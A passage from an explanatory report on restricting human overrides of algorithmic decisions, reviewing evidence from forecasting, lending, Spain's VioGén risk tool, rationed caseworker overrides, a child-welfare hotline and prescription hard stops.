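Two studies suggest that bail judges respond to pressures of this kind. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges' release decisions soon returned to normal. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent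 with judges finding a release that ends badly easier to defend if the algorithm recommended it.

Judges who may not override the algorithm have no way to show that they have improved, unless the court asks them to record what they would have decided. When a judge wants to detain someone but has to follow a recommendation to release, the court can see what that person does after release, which it could not if the judge had full control. But it still cannot see how a defendant would have behaved if the judge wanted to release him and had to follow a recommendation to detain. Judges may also put less effort into decisions that are only recorded, as the model by Athey and colleagues would predict.

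Angelova and colleagues suggest using what the better judges know without identifying exactly who they are. Courts could teach other judges which facts deserve weight and give them regular feedback on released defendants who later committed misconduct. The algorithm's designers could also add facts that the better judges use, such as a history of substance abuse. If that worked, the algorithm would improve in every case, and even the best judges would have less private information to add.

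## Forecasters and lenders who may adjust a prediction only within limits

A company that forecasts next month's sales soon finds out how wrong it was, so it can check every adjustment its staff make. A court can't check its decision to jail a defendant in this way, because it never learns how the defendant would have behaved if released. In most organisations, software produces a forecast and staff then change it by hand. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), case studies often find only a small net gain in accuracy for the hours this takes.

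### Which adjustments improved sales forecasts

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, adjustments by staff made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate. Lowering a forecast was also much more likely to improve it than raising it.

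An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), describes three manufacturers that adjusted 61% to 92% of their monthly forecasts, and a retailer that adjusted 14% of its weekly forecasts in one product group and 8% in another. Staff from departments such as marketing and sales met to review the software's forecasts in light of promotions, weather and stock levels.

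The table shows median errors, where the error is the gap between forecast and actual sales as a percentage of actual sales. An adjustment counts as small if it is below the median size for adjustments in the same direction at the same company.

| Adjustments | Error before | Error after | Small ones in the right direction | Large ones in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
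| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

Fildes and colleagues suggest that the size of an adjustment reflects how reliable the information behind it is. A planner makes a large change when they know a supermarket is about to run a promotion, but only a small one after hearing a doubtful rumour. Adjustments also improved accuracy more for products with steadier sales.

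An adjustment in the right direction still makes a forecast worse if it is more than twice as large as needed. About a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, and nearly another third overshot. The retailer's upward adjustments did worst, perhaps because its staff often confused the sales forecast with the decision about how much to stock. Some of those adjustments may have been safety margins, which make a forecast less accurate but can prevent empty shelves.

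### What the records implied about a ban

If small adjustments are the least reliable, a company could ban them. In the 2006 version, Fildes and colleagues tested this idea on later forecasts they had set aside. They cancelled the smaller half of the adjustments and left the rest unchanged. They compared this with halving every adjustment, and with using a formula that reweighted the software's forecast and the staff's adjustment. They fitted the formula to each company's earlier records, separately for upward and downward adjustments.

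The table shows the average percentage error under each rule, leaving out the most extreme errors.

| Adjustments | Software alone | As adjusted | Smaller half cancelled | All halved | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 45.1% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 36.0% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
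| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.0% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Cancelling the small adjustments raised the average error in three of the four groups and barely changed it in the fourth. The worst upward errors came from large adjustments, which the rule still allowed. Small downward adjustments were mostly in the right direction, so cancelling them removed useful corrections. Fildes and colleagues concluded that preventing small adjustments was unlikely to improve accuracy.

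How bad the ban looks depends on how error is measured. If a shop makes 10 sales and the forecast was 100, the error is 900%, but a forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100%. A few large overestimates can therefore dominate an average. Measured by the median, the ban reduced the retailer's error on upward adjustments from 41.8% to 35.6% and the manufacturers' from 21.7% to 20.0%, but it still gave no improvement on downward adjustments.

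Halving every adjustment lowered the average error for upward adjustments, where staff tended to overreact, but raised it for downward ones, where they had often adjusted too little. In the noise model of the shop manager, one fraction was best for every adjustment, but these companies would have needed at least two, with separate fractions for upward and downward adjustments. The fitted formula allowed for this difference and did best overall.

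All these figures come from recalculating the results of past decisions that staff made when they had full control. Fildes and colleagues warn that staff who know a formula will correct them may put in less effort or distort their adjustments to offset it. For example, a planner who expects the company to halve every adjustment can double each one.

### An experiment with banned adjustments

Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, tested a ban on small adjustments with people who could change their behaviour in response. They did so partly because adjusting takes time. Managers at one pharmaceutical company spent 80 person-hours a month in meetings to adjust forecasts, but improved only 51.3% of them.

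The 130 participants were business students, many of whom had worked in industry for a year or more as part of their degree. Each played a forecaster at a manufacturer and predicted the sales of one product for 41 months. The screen showed past sales, the software's forecast, and notices of upcoming promotions with the estimated effects of similar ones. The software didn't account for promotions, so people had good reason to adjust its forecasts in the nine months with a promotion. In seven other months the screen showed only rumours, such as a sales manager's gut feeling, and the remaining 25 months had neither.

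Chance put each person in one of three groups:

- People in the free group could adjust any forecast by any amount.
- In the restricted group, the software refused adjustments of 31 units or less for products with steady sales, and of 51 units or less for products with erratic sales. The person could then enter a larger adjustment or accept the software's forecast.
- People in the advice group could also adjust freely, but saw a warning if they tried to adjust in a month without a promotion, or to leave the forecast alone in a month with one.

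The researchers set the minimum sizes to rule out most adjustments for random noise but allow nearly all those that a promotion would require. They measured error against the underlying demand in their simulation, before adding unpredictable noise.

| Type of month | Software alone | Free | Restricted | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
| Rumour | 22.4% | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% |
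| Promotion | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
| All months | 22.4% | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% |

The ban made forecasts significantly less accurate. In promotion months, people in the free group cut the software's error by 7.5 percentage points, but those in the restricted group cut it by only 1.3. When error was measured against sales with the noise included, the two groups were almost equal, at 25.1% and 25.4%. The ban did not improve accuracy on either measure, but the size of the harm is less certain.

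People responded to the ban in two ways that the records could not have shown. Some stopped making adjustments that were needed. In promotion months, the restricted group tried to adjust 65% of forecasts, compared with 76% in the free group. Others made their adjustments bigger. The reported percentages imply that the software blocked about 170 adjustments, of which people enlarged about 90 and dropped the rest. In months without a promotion, people enlarged 56 blocked adjustments, and only 8 of those improved the forecast. The average adjustment was 31% of the software's forecast in the restricted group and 23% in the free group.

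The ban reduced the number of needless adjustments. In months without a promotion, the restricted group made about 280, compared with 390 in the equally large free group. But the remaining adjustments were larger and did more damage. People triggered the ban less and less often over the 41 months, yet they did not become more accurate. The ban also did not save them a significant amount of time.

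Advice worked little better, because people who saw the warning against adjusting still adjusted more than three-quarters of the time. They also rated the system less suitable for company forecasters than the restricted group did, giving it an average of 2.85 out of 5, compared with 3.35.

Professional forecasters might respond differently, since the students had no money at stake and learned the minimum adjustment only when the software blocked them. Goodwin and colleagues suggest testing what happens when people know the minimum in advance. Some forecasters might then drop weak hunches, but others would know how much to add.

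### Why a pattern in past overrides can disappear

In the company records, larger adjustments tended to have better reasons behind them, because staff chose the size freely and usually made small changes when they were unsure. A ban on small adjustments gives a planner with a weak hunch an incentive to make a large one, so large adjustments become a less reliable sign of good information.

Suppose a planner makes 40 adjustments of 5 units on worthless hunches and 10 adjustments of 30 units for real promotions. If the forecasts would otherwise have been exact, the hunches add 200 units of error. Applying a ban on adjustments under 20 units to these past records would suggest that it removes all 200. But if the planner responds to the ban by enlarging just 10 of the 40 hunches to 20 units, the error is back to 200. If the ban also discourages the planner from adjusting for one promotion, the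 error rises to 230. In this example, the ban increases the error once the planner enlarges more than a quarter of the blocked adjustments, and people in the experiment enlarged about half.

Limiting the reasons for adjusting a forecast might work better than limiting the size of the adjustment. If the students had kept the software's forecast in the 32 months without a promotion and adjusted like the free group in the other nine, their average error would have been about 20.8%, lower than in any of the three groups. This figure comes from another replay, and people under such a rule might start calling every rumour a promotion. But a company can check whether a promotion took place more easily than it can check how sure a planner was.

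A milder measure is to require forecasters to give reasons for their adjustments. Goodwin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Goodwin in which this requirement reduced needless adjustments without reducing useful ones. Just requiring forecasters to say whether they wanted to adjust the forecast also reduced needless adjustments. Forecasters kept full control in both cases, so they had no ban to get round.

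### A little control makes people readier to use an algorithm

Limited control can also be a concession to people who would otherwise refuse to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this by asking people to predict how well 20 high-school students had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and predicted the student's percentile, a rank on the national scale. They could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, which they knew were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned more for accurate forecasts.

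The table shows how many people chose the model in a laboratory study with 288 participants and an online study with 816. Each participant received only one of these offers.

| What people could change if they chose the model | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
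| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Ten of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | Not tested |

People were much more willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts a little, but how much they could change them made no detectable difference. In both studies, people who could make some changes produced more accurate forecasts than those who could make none. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to more people using the model when they could adjust it, since the forecasts people made on their own were no worse in the group that could not.

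Another laboratory group, which always saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely, also did better than the group that could change nothing. They moved the forecasts by an average of 8.2 percentiles, compared with 4.7 among people who chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by at most 10. These averages aren't fully comparable, because the second includes only people who were willing to use the model.

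A third study compared the methods more fairly by randomly assigning 818 participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles or adjust them freely. After ten forecasts, participants learned how well they had done and chose a method for ten more. Dietvorst and colleagues report that people who had started with limited adjustments did better in the second round than those who had started with free ones. The two groups had been about equally satisfied with their methods.

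People in the online study also used less of the permitted range than might be expected. With a limit of 10, those who chose the model moved its forecasts by 5.0 percentiles on average. If their adjustments had been spread evenly between 0 and 10, capping them at 5 would have given an average of 3.75, but people who actually had a limit of 5 averaged only 2.6. The students facing a minimum made larger adjustments, while these participants seem to have scaled theirs down to fit a maximum. A replay would have been wrong in opposite directions in the two cases.

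### How much accuracy the extra use can buy

A narrow limit also puts a ceiling on the damage that adjusting can do. People with the limit of 2 moved the forecasts by an average of 1.3 percentiles, so they can't have added more than 1.3 to the model's average error. Suppose that people who refuse the model are wrong by 23 percentiles on average (an invented figure), while the model is wrong by 17.5:

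- If people can change nothing and 47% use the model, the average error across everyone is 20.4.
- If people can change each forecast by up to 2 percentiles and 68% use the model, the average error is 19.3 when the changes neither help nor harm, and 20.2 when every change does as much harm as it can.
- If everyone has to use the model unchanged, the average error is 17.5.

Allowing limited adjustments is worthwhile here even in the worst case, but only because people are free to refuse the model. An employer that can require staff to use the model gains nothing from making them more willing, at least in the short run, and should judge the adjustments by whether they improve the predictions. In the long run, staff who dislike a compulsory model may find ways to avoid using it.

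A limit of 2 percentiles also leaves forecasters almost no room to use private information. If a student had been ill on test day, a useful correction might be 30 percentiles. The participants had no such information, since they worked from the same nine facts as the model. Professionals who do have it may soon notice that their changes make little difference, as the tutors overseeing the learning assistant did, and their extra willingness to use the model might then fade. The participants made only twenty forecasts in one session, so the study can't show whether this would happen.

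In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, putting a human in the loop increased uptake of automated decisions but made them less accurate. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that people monitoring the recommendations in that experiment were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones. A cap on adjustments would not have solved that problem.

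Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who could reject the model with people who could adjust it. People who keep full control can also accept an algorithm into their work but give it little weight. In a field experiment at a selective American university, Lee and colleagues tested how much weight admissions officers gave to an algorithm's score. The officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two models chosen at random. The models were about equally accurate overall but placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the scale. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

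A cap on departures from the score would have forced the admissions officers to give it more weight, and would have made admission depend more on which model produced it. We can't judge from the experiment whether the officers were wise to let the score influence them so little, because selective admissions have no single right answer. But the experiment shows that offering experts full control over an algorithm may achieve much less than the student-forecasting studies suggest.

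### A cap on a credit score

A cap works differently when a prediction leads to a yes/no decision, as in lending, because it splits the cases into those a person can decide and those they can't. Suppose a bank approves applicants with a credit score of at least 600 and lets loan officers move the score by up to 20 points. An officer can then reverse the decision only for applicants who score between 580 and 619. If 1,000 applicants have scores spread evenly from 500 to 699, the officer has full control over 200 of the decisions and none over the other 800.

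The split makes some economic sense. Suppose a loan earns the bank £100 if the borrower repays and loses £900 if the borrower defaults. The bank breaks even when the chance of default is 10%, so it sets the cutoff there. If a loan officer approves an applicant at the cutoff on a worthless hunch, the bank loses nothing on average. If the applicant has a 30% chance of default, it loses an average of £200. Now suppose the officer learns that the applicant at the cutoff has just found a permanent job, which lowers the chance of default to 5%. Approval then earns the bank an average of £50. The same news would have to lower the riskier applicant's chance of default by more than 20 percentage points to make approval profitable.

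The cap prevents officers from fully correcting a score that is badly wrong. An applicant might score 540 because the credit agency has confused her with someone of the same name, and the officer could raise her score only to 560. Widening the cap for everyone would also give officers more discretion over other applicants. A separate procedure for correcting the data would fix her score without this drawback. It would also give officers a legitimate alternative to entering false figures, which the loan officers in the earlier study did when they could not change the decision.

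Because of the selective-labels problem, the bank can check the officers' extra approvals but not their refusals. To test the refusals, it could approve a small random sample of the applicants whom officers wanted to refuse, and accept the extra defaults.

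## Police, probation officers and caseworkers whose overrides run one way or are rationed

A cap on changes to a forecast or a credit score usually applies in both directions, but Spain's police may raise and not lower the computed risk that a woman's partner or ex-partner will attack her again. Other organisations could ration overrides or require a supervisor's approval. In this kind of work, a mistake can leave someone in danger, and protecting one person takes time away from protecting another.

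### A risk level that officers may only raise

VioGén is the Spanish government's system for assessing and following up cases of violence against women by partners and ex-partners. Since 2007 it has covered more than 831,500 women. An officer answers questions about the case, such as whether the aggressor used a weapon or showed controlling behaviour, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level.

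The current rules, set out in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025 and define four levels: low, medium, high and extreme. After seeing the computed level, the officer may raise it based on warning signs that the form doesn't cover, but the rules give the officer no equivalent power to lower it. This one-way rule was already in place by 2018.

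The condition about warning signs limits overrides to cases where the officer has private information. An officer who hears from a neighbour that the aggressor is asking where the woman now works can override the tool on that basis. Reassuring information does not permit an override, even though the instructions say the final decision is the officer's.

Officers seem to use this power rarely. Both AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* and Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, cite a 2014 study in which officers kept the computed level in 95% of cases. The figure is old, and the government has revised the forms several times since.

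Published studies suggest that the formula ranks cases fairly well. If one woman suffers a new attack and another does not, the first has the higher score at least 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But Eticas points out that researchers who helped develop VioGén did most of the studies on it. As the comparison of bail algorithms showed, good ranking also doesn't mean that the cutoffs between the levels are in the right places.

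### The case for blocking only one direction

Failing to spot that a woman is in danger can lead to her being killed, while a false alarm mostly takes up police time. In an invented example, police assess 1,000 women, of whom 60 will be in danger of another attack. The formula rates 150 women as high-risk, including 30 of the 60. If officers were free to change any rating, they would raise the risk level for 50 women, including 10 in danger, and lower it for 50 others, including 5 in danger.

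| Arrangement | Women protected | False alarms | Missed dangers | Total errors | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 150 | 120 | 30 | 150 | 85% |
| Officers may raise or lower | 150 | 115 | 25 | 140 | 86% |
| Officers may only raise | 200 | 160 | 20 | 180 | 82% |

The one-way rule gives the lowest accuracy and the fewest missed dangers. Compared with full control, it misses 5 fewer dangers and raises 45 more false alarms, so it does less harm if a missed danger is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would accept that a missed violent attack is that much worse.

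The greater harm from a missed danger isn't enough to justify the rule, though, because officers may already take it into account. Suppose the ministry considers a missed danger 20 times as bad as a false alarm. An officer who agreed, and who judged the risks correctly, would lower a level only when the chance of an attack was below about 5%. Banning those overrides would increase harm by the ministry's own standard. In the example, officers lowered the level for women whose chance of being in danger was 10%, which is too high to justify lowering it at that ratio. A one-way rule therefore makes sense only if officers tend to underestimate danger or give it too little weight.

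In the delegation model, a cap helped because the organisation knew that the person tended to choose too high a level. VioGén's rule instead sets a floor, which suits officers who tend to rate risk too low. If officers lean towards caution, perhaps because nobody will blame them for an unnecessary patrol, the floor will seldom affect them. The ministry might then need to worry more about officers raising levels without good reason.

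### Protection spread thinner

Every risk level requires protective measures, and higher levels require more work. If nothing new happens, police must reassess a medium-risk case within 30 days and a high-risk case within 7. Over 90 days, that is about 3 reassessments for a medium-risk case and 13 for a high-risk one.

A raised level can also be harder to undo. Police can normally close a case only at the low level. If a woman repeatedly declines protection and no court measures are in force, they can also close it at the medium level. An officer who moves her from medium to high therefore removes this way for her to opt out.

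When the required measures exceed what the officers on the case can provide, the Ministerio del Interior tells them to notify whoever controls the staff and equipment, and to log the problem in VioGén. If no more officers arrive, raising one woman's risk level leaves less time for the others.

Suppose the police in the example have enough hours to protect 150 women well, and this prevents 80% of the attacks on those in danger. Under full control, 32 women are attacked: the 25 whose danger the police missed and 7 of the 35 in danger whom they protected. Under the one-way rule, the police spread the same hours over 200 women. If protection then prevents only 60% of attacks, 36 women are attacked: the 20 whose danger the police missed and 16 of the 40 in danger whom they protected. The rule then leads to more attacks, even though the police miss fewer women in danger. It leads to fewer attacks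 than full control only if protection still prevents more than 70% of them.

Officers who think a level is too high may also be able to get around the rule by changing an answer on the form instead of the level, much as the loan officers changed applicants' details. They fill in the form themselves, may answer "don't know" to a question, and can redo the form until they send the file to the court (within 72 hours at most). The instructions make this harder by asking officers to check their answers against several sources and to leave as few "don't knows" as possible.

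### Killings after a low rating

Most public criticism of VioGén has been about risk levels that were too low, which officers are free to raise. In November 2024, Spain had over 100,000 active cases, and VioGén rated about 85% of the women as facing little risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, quotes Gemma Galdon-Clavell, the head of Eticas, as saying that every so often the media report the killing of a woman with a low rating. The article adds that her audit found that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection in 2021 received it.

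Such killings show that a low rating can be disastrously wrong, but not how often the formula fails. When most women have a low rating, most killings may occur in that group even if the formula ranks cases well. Suppose that 85,000 women have a low rating and a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed, while 15,000 have a higher rating and four times that chance. On average, 17 women with a low rating would be killed and 12 with a higher one. Outsiders can't easily check the real figures because, according to another report in the AI Incident Database, the government has not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and has refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit.

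Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from officers' 95% rate of agreement with the algorithm that the algorithm is in effect making the decision. That may be right, but officers might also agree so often because they seldom know anything the form leaves out. If they left risk levels unchanged when they had reason to raise them, that would be over-reliance, which a limit on overrides doesn't prevent.

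The government has responded by changing the tool. According to RTVE's *New protocol to assess the risk of gender victims* (2019), the 2019 version added an alert to the courts about cases likely to lead to more serious violence or murder. The 2025 version abolished the lowest level, "no risk detected". The Ministerio del Interior explains that the name didn't fit, since some of those cases later involved assaults that could be serious. An official quoted by the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025) said the new version also has extra risk indicators and better calibrated formulas, which reduce the risk of error.

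These changes could help women whose officers would never have overridden the risk level. They depend on people noticing the failures, because VioGén does not learn from its results and its cutoffs stay fixed until someone changes them.

### A limited number of overrides

A probation service could instead let officers override the AI in either direction but limit the number of overrides. Each officer would then have to consider whether an override would help in the current case and whether it might help more in a later one.

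Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how best to use a ration of overrides. In their model, a caseworker decides T cases in turn and may override the official rule at most K times. In each case, two households need one housing place. The rule gives it to the household that is worse off, and an override gives it to the other, which may benefit more. The caseworker knows exactly how much an override would gain in the current case but not what later cases will bring.

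The best policy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving the override. That value is how much more the caseworker can expect to gain from the remaining cases by still having the override. It falls as the cases run out, and it is lower when the caseworker has more overrides left.

The smallest example has two cases and one override (T = 2 and K = 1). Suppose that overriding a case gains nothing with probability 1/2, gains 2 with probability 1/4 and gains 10 with probability 1/4:

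1. In the second case, there is nothing left to save the override for, so the caseworker takes any gain. The expected gain is 2/4 + 10/4 = 3.
2. In the first case, the caseworker should therefore override only for a gain of at least 3. That means overriding for 10 but not for 2.
3. The expected total is 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 3 = 4.75.

If the caseworker used the override on the first gain, whatever its size, the expected total would be 4.5. With no ration, the caseworker could take every gain and expect 6. The ration therefore lowers the expected total by 1.25, to 4.75, even when the caseworker uses the override perfectly.

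Rationing overrides also makes outcomes depend on timing, even before the ration runs out. A household for which an override would gain 2 may get it at one time but not at another.

### Rare cases with large gains

The best way to use a limited number of overrides depends on whether the gains are similar in size or concentrated in a few cases. All three sets of gains in the table average 3 per case, so for each set the caseworker should override in the first case only if the gain is at least 3.

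| Possible gains from an override | Chance of using it in the first case | Expected total with one override | Expected total with no ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50%) or 6 (50%) | 50% | 4.50 | 6 |
| 0 (50%), 2 (25%) or 10 (25%) | 25% | 4.75 | 6 |
| 0 (50%), 2 (49%) or 202 (1%) | 1% | 4.99 | 6 |

When nearly all the benefit comes from rare emergencies, a caseworker who uses rationed overrides well will hardly ever override early on. Pokharel and colleagues ran simulations, also with two cases and one override. When households differed little in how much they would benefit, the caseworker used the override in the first case just over a third of the time. In the most extreme simulation, where gains were very rare and very large, the caseworker did so less than 1% of the time. A manager who saw only the override rate might mistake that patience for over-reliance on the AI.

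The scale of the gains doesn't affect when the caseworker overrides. If every gain in the example doubles, the value of saving the override also doubles, from 3 to 6, and the caseworker still overrides the first case only for the largest gain. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for any number of cases and overrides, and for many common distributions of gains.

### When a ration can pay for itself

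If people correctly judged the gain from each override, they would never make a harmful one, so rationing overrides could not improve decisions and might make them worse. A ration therefore makes sense only if people misjudge some overrides.

Suppose that a probation officer's gains of 10 are real, but the apparent gains of 2 are hunches with an average effect of −3. With no ration, the officer acts on every apparent gain, and the expected total over two cases is 3.5, down from 6 when the gains of 2 were real. With one override, the officer uses it in the first case only if the gain is 10 and otherwise saves it for the second, and the expected total is about 3.8. The ration now helps slightly, because the harm it prevents outweighs the gains it blocks.

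In this example, the ration helps only if the hunches do more than 2 units of harm on average. If they are merely worthless, the ration lowers the expected total from 5 to about 4.4, because it also blocks some of the real gains of 10.

Blocking only the hunches would bring the expected total back to 5. But the service can't see how strong an officer's reasons are, and probation officers who had to show a large gain might exaggerate them. The students in the forecasting experiment similarly enlarged their adjustments when the software refused small ones. A ration is harder to evade this way because an exaggerated reason still uses up an override.

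Officers with few overrides might examine each case more carefully before using one. The model leaves out this possible benefit because it assumes that they already know the gain from overriding. But officers might also stop looking for private information once they have used up their overrides, which would be the same loss of effort that Athey and colleagues describe.

### Overrides in homelessness services

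Pokharel and colleagues also looked at records from St. Louis, where caseworkers placed homeless households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The records run from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers used their own judgement rather than a scoring tool, so the researchers had to infer a standard rule. They trained a simple decision tree to predict placements from 34 facts about each household, and counted a placement as an override when it differed from the prediction.

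Overrides varied with the supply of places. When 4.4 more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would override a prediction of transitional housing and send the household to a shelter were 19% lower. The odds of the opposite override were 10% higher, though that result was only marginally significant. Overrides were also more common on Mondays than on other weekdays, and more common in October, when the US federal fiscal year begins, than in most later months.

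The model predicts this pattern if free places make an override easier and most gains are of similar size. But there are also simpler explanations. For example, households that wait over a weekend may be in a worse state by Monday, so more of them may need something other than the usual placement. Pokharel and colleagues therefore treat the calendar results as descriptive. The records don't show how much each household gained, so we can't tell from them whether caseworkers saved their overrides for the best cases or whether the overrides helped. These caseworkers also had no fixed ration of overrides, so the data are weak evidence about what a ration would do.

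### Call screeners who corrected faulty scores

Tighter limits look less attractive when the tool breaks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from public records such as earlier contact with child-welfare services. A software fault gave them the wrong scores for some families.

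If a child's score for risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the screen labelled an investigation mandatory. A call screener could still decide against investigating, but only with a supervisor's approval. The rule made overrides harder in one direction but did not limit their number.

The fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores, which let them compare calls with similar displayed scores but different correct ones. It would have been unethical to create such errors deliberately for an experiment.

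Call screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they requested an investigation for almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, and for only 15% of the other investigated families in that range. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the displayed score made little difference to whether one took place.

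Scores that were too high were harder to correct. The county investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled as mandatory investigations, and 57% of those it labelled that way by mistake. Under automation, all the mistaken labels would have led to investigations, but staff and supervisors rejected 43% of them. Lower on the scale, call screeners showed no clear sign of correcting scores that were too high.

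Some of the remaining 57% may not have been errors. A mistaken label means that the displayed score was wrong, but the call itself may still have given good reason to investigate. Needless investigations, however, probably took time from other children. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the county investigating as many calls as its resources allowed.

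A fixed ration of overrides could have done serious harm here. Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 calls and allows 100 overrides, which is normally plenty. If a fault makes 250 recommendations wrong, at least 150 of them will stand, however good the staff are. Requiring a supervisor's approval can work better, because staff can override more scores when more are wrong. An upward-only rule like VioGén's would have allowed the best-supported corrections, but would have stopped staff from rejecting the mistaken mandatory labels.

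The study can't show whether the county would have done better without the approval rule, because it had no comparison group of staff who didn't need approval. The rule may have discouraged some good overrides as well as bad ones. The tool seems to have been useful despite the fault. After its introduction, social workers took on 21% of investigated families as new cases, up from 18%, and the share offered no services fell from 63% to 56%. Other changes over the same period could have contributed.

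The call screeners were unusually well placed to catch the tool's errors. They heard the calls, and they could look up the correct records in a separate system when the tool had read them as zeros. They had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start after a tool is introduced would do as well, and suggest that these staff may need training in how to use the other sources of information.

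## Doctors facing orders that the computer will not accept

Call screeners at the child-welfare hotline could reject a faulty label if a supervisor agreed. Some hospital software goes further and immediately blocks a doctor's order. When a doctor enters a prescription, the system typically checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows an alert if it finds a possible problem. These checks are mostly fixed rules that people wrote, such as "if the patient takes drug A and the doctor orders drug B, show this message", rather than models that learned from data. This report includes them because hospitals have used them to take away the doctor's final say in real care, and researchers measured the results.

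### Alerts that doctors dismiss

TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* distinguishes three kinds of alert. A passive alert shows information and requires no response. A soft stop interrupts the order until the doctor gives a reason for going ahead. Both leave the doctor with full control. A hard stop blocks the order, though in some systems someone else, such as a pharmacist, can release it.

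Doctors override most alerts when they are free to do so. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that physicians overrode 90% of drug interaction warnings. A preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the figure at about 80%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

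Many of these dismissals are sensible. The rule may check only for two drug names, and not for whether the doctor has already ordered extra blood tests. Others result from alert fatigue, in which people see so many pointless warnings that they stop reading them. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

That range makes it impossible to say in general whether hospitals should ban overrides. Suppose doctors override 800 of 1,000 alerts. If 3.2% of those overrides are inappropriate, a hard stop would block about 774 sound orders to prevent 26 bad ones. If 90% are inappropriate, it would block 80 sound orders to prevent 720 bad ones. The reasons doctors type in don't help much in telling these situations apart, since one of the most common is "Will monitor".

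### A near-hard stop in two Philadelphia hospitals

In a randomised trial, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a stronger block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. According to Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions with proven importance, so it was a good candidate for a strict rule.

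The researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians (doctors in training), into two groups. If clinicians in the first group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once, they saw a pop-up message that the system could not process the order. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that clinicians could get around the block by noting on the order that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. These exceptions made the block a "nearly" hard stop. In the second group, a pharmacist phoned clinicians who had ordered both drugs, as was usual practice.

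The researchers counted a response as the desired one if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert.

| Group | Alerts analysed | Drug not reordered | Drug reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-hard stop | 194 | 111 (57.2%) | 83 |
| Usual practice | 148 | 20 (13.5%) | 128 |

Clinicians facing the stop dropped 111 of their 194 orders. At the usual rate of 13.5%, they would have dropped about 26, so the stop changed roughly 85 decisions.

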